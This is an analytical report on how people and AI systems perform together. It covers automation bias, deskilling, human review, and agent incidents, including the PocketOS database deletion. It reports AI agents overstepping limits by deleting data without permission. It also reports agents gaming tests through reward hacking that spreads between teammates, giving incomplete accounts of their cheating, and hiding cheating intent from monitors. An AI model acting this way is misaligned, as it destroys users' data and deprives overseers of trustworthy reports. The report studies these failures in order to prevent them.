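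Another experiment tested how people perform when an AI misses a problem. Ten British screening readers examined 60 cases with and without an AI's prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. If the same happened with Radpour's AI, which misses 30% of hazards, the person would miss 61% of those. The pair would then miss 0.3 × 0.61 = 18.3% of all hazards, barely better than the 20% the person misses alone. If the person also ignored one correct warning in 40, the pair would do no better than the person alone. The study was small and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, but it measured how often people miss what the AI misses, which Radpour's calculation leaves out.

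Relying on the absence of an alert from a good AI system can be locally rational, because it is real evidence that nothing is wrong. But the person then contributes least in the cases where human checking is most needed.

Sánchez describes an experiment in which wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. Training may not be enough to prevent this. In a randomised trial, 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in AI still reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them wrong advice. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the training may have helped somewhat.

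People can also be more sceptical of an AI than of a colleague. In Sossavi and colleagues' study, the odds that second readers would correct an equally wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI. They also corrected 19.1% of errors when they knew whether the first reader was a person or an AI, compared with 13.6% when they didn't know. But most of their extra corrections of the AI were of false alarms, which a reader can check by looking at the marked spot. A missed cancer has no mark to check, so being sceptical of the AI's marks does little to help readers find the cancers it misses.

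### What happens when the AI is switched off

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI that marks possible polyps during a colonoscopy, and used it only on some days. The study compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4% of 648 after.

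After the AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies done with it and 22.4% of those done without it. The AI seems to have helped by that comparison, but the rate with it was no better than the 28.4% before its introduction. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit reported in randomised trials of AI may come from doctors doing worse in the group without it.

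The fall in detection has other possible explanations. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity to see more patients from the waiting list, so the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking, so they can't tell whether doctors lost skill or just hurried. The two clinics with the highest detection rates beforehand had the largest falls, which could partly be chance. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

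In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no lasting loss of skill. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and recorded how often each doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
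| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while using the AI was statistically significant. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change in either group between the phases before and after AI use. But three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and the results for experienced doctors are compatible with a modest loss.

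The two studies can both be right. The Polish doctors were still alternating between days with and without the AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary. If so, it may reflect reduced attention more than lost skill, and doctors might recover soon after they stop using the AI. Learning with AI might even help. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report better later performance among doctors who had trained with it, though they studied only six doctors.

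Results also differ on which doctors benefit from AI. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, a Danish trial with 795 patients, found adenomas in 59.1% of patients with AI and 46.6% without. The gain was significant among experts but not among less experienced doctors, the opposite of the Norwegian result. A hospital therefore can't safely assume that a result from another country's doctors applies to its own.

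### Feedback between human and AI judgements

The AI's errors can also come from people and then influence other people. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), fifty people looked briefly at sets of 12 faces and judged whether each set was more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people gave that answer 53% of the time. An image-recognition model trained on their answers then classified 65% of new sets as more sad.

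A new group of 50 people did the task, first alone and then with the model. In each round with the model, they answered before seeing the model's answer and could then change theirs. Alone, they called 49.9% of the sets sad. With the model, they initially called an average of 56.3% sad, rising to 61.4% in the last block of trials. They had picked up the model's bias from earlier rounds. People who saw other people's answers instead of the model's showed no such change.

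The model exaggerated the bias because the answers it learned from were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on correct answers with a 3% bias added, it reproduced the 3%. When they trained it on random answers with the same small bias, it classified every set as sad, because the bias was the only pattern that could improve its predictions. People's careless errors can therefore become a consistent error in the machine, and consistent errors are easier for the next person to learn.

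Learning from an AI can also make people more accurate. In another task, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were heading right. After working with an accurate algorithm, their own average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. With a biased algorithm, their estimates shifted in the direction of its bias. The two effects were equally large by the study's measures, but people thought the biased algorithm had influenced them less than the accurate one had.

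These experiments were short and tested judgements that few people make for a living. In the faces experiment, the researchers did not retrain the model on the second group's answers to see whether the bias would keep growing. Still, the experiments show that a person's error rate before they start using an AI may not predict their error rate a month later.

### When the combination does better

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two working alone. These experiments predate today's much stronger models, but the pattern behind the averages is still useful. The combination outperformed both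 people and AI alone when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same design for different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% correct | 73% | 90% |

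The component calculation assumes that a person and an AI together succeed whenever at least one of them is right. If their errors on the hotel reviews were independent, this would happen about 1 − 0.45 × 0.27 ≈ 88% of the time. But when they disagree, someone has to decide which is right, and people who are only a little better than chance at the task will often choose wrongly. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI, though they did not test this.

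The right comparison for a human-AI pair depends on the decision. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that beating the unaided person is a weak test when the AI is more accurate, since the person could pass it by accepting every recommendation. It is still the relevant test for a hospital that must keep doctors in charge and is deciding whether to buy the AI. A firm that already uses an AI and is considering adding a human reviewer should compare the pair with the AI alone.

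Later work suggests that the experiments gave people little chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same research and found that only 10 of the 74 studies ever told participants whether their answers were right. When people received both the AI's explanations and this feedback, people and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone by 0.30 standard deviations. With explanations but no feedback, they tended to do worse by 0.31. The 0.30 benefit is uncertain, with a range that includes zero, and none of the studies varied feedback while keeping everything else the same. The result is still plausible, because an explanation can make wrong advice persuasive if people never find out that it was wrong.

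The best evidence that combining humans and AI can work in practice comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial with 105,934 women. Ordinarily, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the trial, an AI gave each mammogram a risk score, sent low- and intermediate-risk cases to one radiologist and high-risk cases to two, and marked suspicious areas. Sánchez reports that radiologists with the AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and had 44% less reading to do.

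MASAI also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Some are new, but others were missed at the last screening by both the radiologists and the AI, so the count helps check for joint misses. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with the AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Radiologists may still have relied too much on the AI in individual cases when it flagged nothing, but the trial found no sign that this outweighed the AI's help. It did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many women were treated for cancers that would never have harmed them.

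Results for open-ended diagnosis are less encouraging. In a randomised trial, 50 doctors scored 76% on difficult written cases with GPT-4, a language model from 2023, and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a modest improvement in a later trial that gave doctors information in stages. Sánchez proposes that AI helps most when its output is easy to check. A radiologist can check a mark on a mammogram by looking at it, but checking a diagnosis takes about as much thought as making one. This proposal fits the trials well, although nobody has tested it directly.

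### Testing the person and the AI together

These findings suggest measuring the performance of the person alone before the AI is introduced, the AI alone, the two together, and the person alone again some months later. Without the first measurement, the Polish clinics would have seen only that doctors did better on days with the AI. Radpour also wants tests to record how often the person and the AI miss the same hazard and how often people act on warnings. These records would replace the assumptions in the simple calculation with data.

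The test also has to take place in the real workflow. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* used 115,973 past mammograms to simulate replacing the second reader with Google's AI, and detection rose by 17.7% in the simulation. When the researchers ran the AI at 12 working sites, the new images differed enough from the old ones that the researchers had to adjust its threshold. The AI did not influence patients' care at those sites, so the researchers could not learn from this stage how radiologists would respond to it.

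In a realistic test, hazards must be as rare as they are in practice, so the test has to be large and expensive. If five in every 1,000 women have cancer, a trial with 1,000 women in each group would include only about five cancers per group. Few hospitals could repeat a trial the size of MASAI. They could instead add a few known cases to their ordinary work, but adding too many would make cancer seem common and change the behaviour they wanted to measure.

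Measuring how often people overrule the AI is easy, but the result is hard to interpret. If a reviewer never overrules it, the reviewer may be inattentive or the AI may be excellent. Hospitals also cannot rely on individual users to notice that a system is performing badly. Sánchez describes a model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals were using before anyone tested it independently. The test found that the model missed two-thirds of cases and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not calculate either figure.

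### A score for socio-technical alignment

In *The Missing Variable*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) propose including the relationship between people, AI and organisation in the calculation of risk. Engineers commonly describe a risk as a set of possible accidents, each with a likelihood and consequences. Flehmig and colleagues multiply this by a number they call socio-technical alignment, which is greater than 0 and at most 2. A value below 1 reduces the risk, and a value above 1 increases it. The number depends on how transparent the AI is, how competent and suitably trusting its operators are, and how strong the organisation's training and safety culture are. All three have to be good for the number to fall below 1.

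One example is a system for refuelling ships with liquid hydrogen. An AI predicts whether leaking hydrogen will reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds, which gives operators time to act before an automatic shutdown. Engineers could add one component to monitor the AI and another to check its input data. A conventional assessment would usually show that these additions reduce the risk, but it can easily leave out how they affect operators. If operators don't understand the monitor, or it contradicts the AI, the additions may confuse them and increase the risk.

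The number itself is less convincing. It can't exceed 2, so bad interaction can at most double the risk, whereas a correlation of only 0.3 raised the probability of a joint miss from 1% to 3.7% in the laboratory example. It also applies equally to every possible accident, though the same AI might make one kind of accident less likely and another more likely. Flehmig and colleagues say that they have not properly validated it or decided how to weight its three parts, and they calculate no value for the hydrogen system. They accept that the conventional equation can include these effects indirectly, through the likelihoods. An analyst with data on how often operators miss a leak when the AI is silent should use that figure, because it shows which interaction needs fixing. Without such data, the three parts of the score are more useful as a checklist than as a number.

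### When adding a human reviewer works

A human reviewer is a common remedy for an unreliable AI. But a reviewer can introduce errors as well as remove them. If *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *d* the share of its correct answers that the reviewer wrongly changes, the final error rate is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*d*

Suppose the AI is wrong 2% of the time, and the reviewer corrects 40% of its errors but spoils 1% of its correct answers. The final error rate is 0.012 + 0.0098, or about 2.2%, slightly worse than with no reviewer. A more accurate AI leaves the reviewer fewer errors to fix and more correct answers to spoil. As AI overtakes people at more tasks, human review will more often make results worse, as it did with the hotel reviews.

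A human reviewer is most likely to help when they are good at the task or know something the AI doesn't, such as what a patient said on arrival. They also need enough time to check and the authority to disagree. Sánchez notes that someone can satisfy a rule requiring human oversight by signing a recommendation without examining it.

Keeping the human and AI judgements separate at first also helps. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, so a low score could not reassure them. Cases with a high enough AI risk score went to a discussion meeting even if neither radiologist had marked them. Researchers found this arrangement superior to conventional reading, though it saves less work than replacing a reader, since both radiologists still read every image.

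Keeping the reviewer's and the AI's judgments separate on each case does not prevent slower changes in the reviewer's judgment. Glickman and Sharot's participants absorbed the model's bias even though they always answered first. Reviewers therefore also need to find out regularly which answers were right. In cancer screening this can take years, because a cancer that both the reviewer and the AI missed may be discovered only when the patient falls ill. Until then, regular sessions without the AI, using cases whose outcomes the hospital already knows, would give reviewers some of that feedback. They would also show whether the reviewers' own detection rate has fallen.

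## Incidents involving AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through software tools over many steps rather than only answering questions. When an agent does damage, there may have been no human operating it, and people can easily treat the model as the faulty part, as they once treated the pilot. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The full headline of Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) describes the tool as going "rogue". OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an intergovernmental organisation's incident monitor, attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision". Amazon, which sells its own coding agent, attributed an outage involving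 that agent to user error, which also places the cause in a single part of the system.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published a detailed account of one incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it found a login credential that did not match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data.

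To delete the Railway storage volume, the agent needed a token, a digital key that lets software give commands to an online service. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it could also delete data. Railway's system carried out the command without asking for confirmation. Railway kept the volume's backups inside the volume itself, so the command deleted both the live customer data and the backups.

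The next day, Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered everything, according to the company's own account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Crane and Railway both have reputations to protect. Neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a statement when Tom's Hardware reported the recovery in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*.

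Each of the rival explanations suggests its own remedy.

| Suspected part | Case against it | Remedy | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | It deleted a volume without being asked and without checking what was on it | A model that stops and asks | Prevents it, if the model always stops |
| The user | PocketOS left a powerful token where the agent could read it | Keep such tokens out of the agent's reach | Prevents it |
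| The access token | It was meant for web addresses but could delete data | Limit each token to one kind of operation | Prevents it |
| The infrastructure provider | It deleted the volume at once, though anyone using its dashboard had 48 hours to undo a deletion | Apply the same delay to commands from software | Makes the deletion reversible |
| The backup design | The backups disappeared with the data | Keep a recent copy somewhere else | Limits the loss to data newer than the copy |

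Almost any one of these changes would have spared the rental firms most of their trouble, so the facts alone do not establish a single cause. The changes differ in how much they depend on judgement. A more careful model has to be careful every time, whereas a 48-hour delay works whether the command comes from an agent, a tired engineer or a thief, provided somebody notices in time. Crane had contacted Railway within ten minutes. Railway has since introduced the delay.

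Crane wrote that every Railway token has unlimited power. Abdelwahab replied that narrower ones existed, but conceded that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. But the narrower tokens he described mostly limit where a command applies, such as to one project, rather than what it can do. PocketOS presumably wanted to change the web addresses of its live service, so a token restricted to that service might still have been able to delete its data.

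Some of Railway's users blamed Crane. When a customer, sungkhum, asked in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* what the company was doing about its safeguards, someone replied that people should be fine if they didn't leave a key "in a random file like this guy did". Crane says he would never have stored the token there if he had known what it could do. If that is true, his action was locally rational, though he has an obvious reason to say it. He could also have kept a recent copy of the data with another company.

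Crane wants a confirmation step that an agent can't complete by itself, but his first example is typing the name of the volume, which an agent can do easily. A text message to a person would be harder for an agent to get around. Crane also calls the deletion "inevitable", but people seldom describe an accident that way before it happens. Railway could test the claim by counting how many deletion commands came from agents over the previous year and how many of those deletions someone regretted.

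### The agent's confession

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, had not checked, and had "violated every principle I was given". Crane presents this reply as the agent "on the record". The reply is good evidence that the deletion conflicted with the agent's rules, but anyone could see that by comparing the two.

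The agent's later explanation is much weaker evidence of why it acted. When a model explains itself afterwards, it produces new text in response to a new question, and here the question came from someone who had just lost his database. "I guessed" may describe what happened during the task, or it may just be a plausible thing to write after such an outcome. A person's explanation after an accident has some of the same problems.

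Tests of other models show that a model's account of its conduct can be inaccurate. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, Britain's AI Security Institute asked models whether they had done anything prohibited during cybersecurity tests. The models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and they described those attempts as wrong less than half the time. They mostly admitted too little, so the result doesn't show that a model will confess to something it did not do.

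The reasoning a model writes before it acts can also be misleading. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for cheating, describes an agent that had to design a protein for an assessment. The agent wrote that it should not look at a colleague's submitted designs, then opened the file containing them in its next action.

Even if it was accurate, the agent's confession left out most of the table above, including the token's powers, the missing delay and the location of the backups. An investigator can still use the statement as a lead. If the agent really took the volume for a test copy, a clear label reading "production" should have stopped it. Unlike with a pilot or a ferry crew, engineers could test this by restoring the files and instructions to their earlier state, running the agent a few hundred times with and without the label, and counting the deletions.

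### User error at Amazon

In December 2025, an outage in one of Amazon's 39 cloud regions affected a service that customers use to track their spending. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* relays a Financial Times report that linked the outage to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. It also denied the newspaper's claim of a second such event.

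According to The Decoder, the Financial Times found that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which such changes normally require. Engadget reports that managers had also set a goal for 80% of staff to use the tool every week. Gizmodo accepts that a person could have made the same error, but points out that the AI made it in this case.

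Amazon's argument shows that the permissions were dangerous, but not that the agent made no difference. Suppose an engineer with excessive permissions wrongly deletes a working system once in 100,000 tasks, and an agent with the same permissions does so once in 1,000. The same misconfiguration would then be a hundred times as dangerous with the agent. Nobody has published the real rates. Amazon later introduced compulsory peer review for access to live systems, which also fits poorly with its label for the incident. Peer review changes how engineers, agents and permissions work together, and a company that blamed only a careless user would have had less reason to introduce it.

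### Outages without a misbehaving agent

The outages of November 2026 are a useful contrast because the AI involved seems to have done what people wanted. Over about a week, Americans had trouble with flights, email and bank payments. Officials ruled out a coordinated cyberattack. Forlini's Fortune article *'A failure of implementation'* (2026) reports that AI models had been finding security flaws in software much faster than before, and that technicians were hurrying to patch them before attackers could use them. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked botched patches to the banking outages and to the failure of an internal communications system at the National Security Agency.

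Bank of America had 3,000 of its own staff patching flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed, and had hired 1,000 contractors to help them. A hypothetical example shows how patching on this scale can cause outages without any bad patch standing out. A bank used to install 50 patches a month, each with a one in 1,000 chance of causing an outage, so it expected one outage every 20 months. It now installs 1,000 a month with less testing, and the chance for each rises to three in 1,000. The bank should now expect three outages a month, 60 times as many as before, even though 997 of every 1,000 patches cause no outage.

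Experts disagreed about whether anyone had made a mistake. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, called the disruption a failure of implementation, because the person approving a patch sees a recommendation but not the other systems the patch affects. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance called it a phase companies have to go through, like closing a cracked bridge for repairs. Both may be right if some disruption was worth accepting and better information would have reduced it.

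The evidence is limited and comes largely from a senator's office and from executives who describe the problem in general terms. It does not explain the grounded flights. Forlini also notes that the AI tools may have exaggerated how serious the flaws were, in which case the AI contributed an error. But if the account is broadly correct, a more accurate AI would have found more flaws and made the rush worse.

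### What agents pick up from one another

Many companies now run agents in teams, where each can read the others' work. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied more than 1,600 records of such teams running on seven software frameworks. They identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups. Problems in system design made up 44.2% of the failures, misalignment between agents 32.3%, and poor checking of the result 23.5%. They improved results by up to 15.6% by changing the agents' roles and organisation while keeping the same model.

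In the published version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, annotators' agreement on how to classify failures was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. That is high compared with the accident methods, but agreeing on a label is easier than agreeing on a cause. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for each failure because several causes may interact. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) objects that an engineer can't tell from a system's design which of the first paper's 14 types of failure to expect. The first paper also used models from the GPT-4 era, and today's models may produce those types in different proportions.

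Experiments give stronger evidence that a team can change what its members do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on reward hacking, which means passing a check without doing the task it is meant to verify. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test and told agents to report any task they could not complete.

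When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, which marked each piece as accepted or rejected. When the record held only honest work, 4% cheated. When it included a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, 94% did. The model and the rule against cheating were the same in both cases.

Several of the experiments then changed one feature of the arrangement at a time.

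- One sentence telling single agents that the system accepts code which passes the visible tests was enough to make 30 of 68 cheat, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence.
- An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated.
- After a warning from an honest teammate, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not marked the cheat as accepted, and 82% if it had.

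Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence than the others because, beyond planting the original cheaters, Vaid did not control which agents had a cheating neighbour. When the networks moved on to a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

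The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents working on mathematical proofs with a shared library that automatically added every proof the checker accepted. One agent's fake proofs entered the library, and other agents learned from them. According to tbreak, all the agents ran the same model, but 24% reported the cheating and 62% never noticed it, so the model alone can't explain the difference.

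Anderson concludes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that safety properties often fail to carry over from single agents to groups. This clearly holds for Vaid's agents, and testing them one at a time would have missed it. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests and making sure that warnings reach the team before then, neither of which requires changing the model.

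### How much depends on the model

Vaid's results also contain the best argument for blaming the component, here the model. About 80% of the agents ran OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, and seeing a record of an accepted cheat led nearly all of them to cheat too. When Vaid showed the same record to 84 agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, all of them followed the rule and reported the faulty test.

A larger comparison supports the same conclusion. In December 2026 Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, launched a public tracker of its safety tests. It funds the tracker itself, but also does private work for AI developers. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the results for reward hacking. On the same 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both 4.1%, Grok 4.7 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash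 62.8%. The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. Pilots confused the B-17's switches regardless of experience or skill, which was a good reason to stop looking for careless pilots, but these models behaved very differently in the same scenarios.

Other studies kept the model fixed and also found large differences. Phan and colleagues ran six models both in their developers' own software and in a general-purpose alternative. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models the same security challenges with either no instruction about cheating, a mild one or a severe one.

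| What changed | What stayed the same | Lowest and highest cheating rates |
|---|---|---|
| The model (Gray Swan) | 25 scenarios | 0.8% and 62.8% |
| The software around Muse Spark 1.3 (Phan and colleagues) | Model and tasks | 41.6% and 96.6% |
| The instructions (Kouremetis and colleagues) | Models and tasks | 8.5% and 33.0%, on average |
| Teammates' work in the record (Vaid) | Model and rule | 4% and 94% |

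The rows use different tasks and definitions of cheating, so they can't show whether the model or its surroundings matters more. The effect of the surroundings also depends on the model. Changing the software shifted Muse Spark's result by 55 percentage points but Grok 4.6's by only half a point, from 86.4% to 86.9%. Even under the severe instruction, eight of the 22 models passed some challenges by cheating. None of these studies measured how often agents delete things they shouldn't, so they don't show which model would have avoided the PocketOS deletion.

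A fault in a model can also affect every customer at once, unlike one nurse's carelessness, because all customers get the same weights, the numbers set by training. Anderson warns that misbehaviour may therefore coincide across many copies. OpenAI identified reward gaming as a contributing factor in its agents' breach of another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. If a fault like that comes from training, repairing one customer's setup won't fix it for the others.

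### When to replace or retrain the model

To help locate a fault, engineers can test different models in the same setting and the same model in different settings. If the problem occurs with one model across settings, as it largely does with Grok 4.6, the right remedy is to replace or retrain that model. If several good models show the same problem in one setting, the setting needs fixing. With gpt-5.6-luna, the problem appears mainly in one combination of model and setting, so a company could sensibly change either the model or the shared record.

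When a model is retrained, every copy of it carries the correction, an advantage that no remedy for human error has. AISI found no tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less often, and concluded that training methods substantially shape the behaviour. It calls training models not to cheat a "more fundamental fix" than catching them, though not an easy one. Developers can also catch a fault before release. Phan and colleagues report that Anthropic rolled back a training run after its agents learned to game a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers.

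However, the fault in the component has earlier causes. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's explanation that models often learn to cheat in training, where a check can reward them even if they have skipped the work. People designed that check and decided how much time to spend looking for flaws in it. A developer that retrains the model but keeps the same checks may reproduce the fault, particularly if competition is shortening the time for testing, as in the accounts of drift.

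Replacing one agent with another can introduce a different weakness. In Gray Swan's tests of prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads, Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places in the ranking for cheating. A company that needs an agent to read strangers' emails might reasonably choose a different one from a company that needs an agent to write code honestly.

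A low rate of cheating can also add up to a high risk. If an agent has 100 opportunities to cheat and independently takes each with a probability of 0.8%, the chance that it cheats at least once is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. That is far too high for an action that nobody can undo. Choosing the best model is worthwhile, but it does not replace the 48-hour delay.

### Whether a model can be locally rational

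Investigators who assume local rationality ask why an action made sense to the person at the time. Much of this method also works for AI agents. An investigator can often read the exact instructions, files and messages an agent had, which is more than anyone can recover about a pilot. Asking what the PocketOS agent could see about that volume is more useful than calling it rogue. In Vaid's experiments, agents often wrote that they copied an earlier cheat because the record showed it had been accepted. Vaid rightly trusts the experiments that changed the label more, since written reasoning can omit the real causes.

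*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that models cheated even though they showed awareness that users did not want this and disavowed cheating when asked. Ignorance of the rules therefore does not explain the cheating. It may still have made sense given what training had rewarded, but this claim, like similar claims about people, needs evidence other than the action itself. Developers could test it by closing the loophole in the training checks and seeing whether the cheating declines.

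AISI found that when models acknowledged a prohibited action, they often described it as allowed, so in some cases they may have misunderstood the rules. Clearer rules would help with such misunderstandings but would do little to stop a model that knowingly breaks them.

Local rationality also protects workers from punishment for doing what any colleague would have done. This concern for fairness hardly applies to software, so it need not stop a company from withdrawing a faulty model. But penalties can backfire in training too. Vaid cites research in which developers penalised models when a monitor found signs of cheating in their written reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the models kept cheating but stopped writing down their intention to cheat.

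## Who is responsible when an error has many sources

The fairness of blame matters when someone may be sacked, sued or prosecuted after an accident. Accident reports often merge three questions: what caused the harm, who is to blame, and who should prevent a repeat. The answers can differ. After the Tempe crash that killed Elaine Herzberg, the city replaced paving that had encouraged pedestrians to cross there. The paving may well have been one of the causes, and the city was the right body to change it, but few people would blame whoever laid it for her death.

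American negligence law treats cause and blame separately. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists what a claimant generally has to prove: a duty of care, a breach of it, that the breach in fact caused the injury, a close enough legal connection between the two, and damage. A careful driver who hits a child running out from behind a van has caused an injury without breaching any duty. Texting through a red light is a breach even if the driver hits nobody.

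### Whether emergence removes blame

Some people conclude from the systems view that nobody is to blame for an accident. Set out in full, the argument is:

1. The accident came from many causes interacting, and none of them would have been enough alone.
2. Nobody could have foreseen that interaction.
3. People are to blame only for harm they could have foreseen.
4. So nobody is to blame.

The first premise is usually true, but it gives little support to the conclusion. Suppose one electrician leaves a cable live and another skips the test that would have detected it. Neither omission alone would have electrocuted anyone, but both electricians were still careless.

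The second premise confuses foreseeing a particular sequence of events with foreseeing a hazard. The Tempe operator could not have known that Herzberg would cross that night, but someone who looks down for a third of a trip should expect to be looking down at the start of about a third of the emergencies. Dekker and colleagues criticise an aviation safety group's summary of negligence, which requires reasonable care to avoid acts that a person can reasonably foresee are likely to cause harm. The words "reasonably" and "likely" mean that this standard requires only the judgement of probability that Dekker and colleagues accept people can make.

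Courts have drawn the same distinction. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a British case from 1963, workers left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords held the workers' employer liable because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

The third premise is reasonable when people are blamed for an outcome, but they can also deserve blame for taking a risk, as drunk drivers do even when they hit nobody.

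Dekker and colleagues draw a narrower conclusion that is easier to defend. They argue that it is unfair to single out an everyday decision for punishment when many similar decisions were made and only hindsight makes this one stand out. If fifty managers sign similar waivers and one waiver precedes a disaster, punishing only the manager who signed it amounts to punishing bad luck. This argument protects decisions that looked ordinary and reasonable beforehand. Whether a particular decision looked that way is a question of fact that can't be answered by appealing to emergence.

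### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to the nearest human operator when that person is blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had limited control over the system. Blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation.

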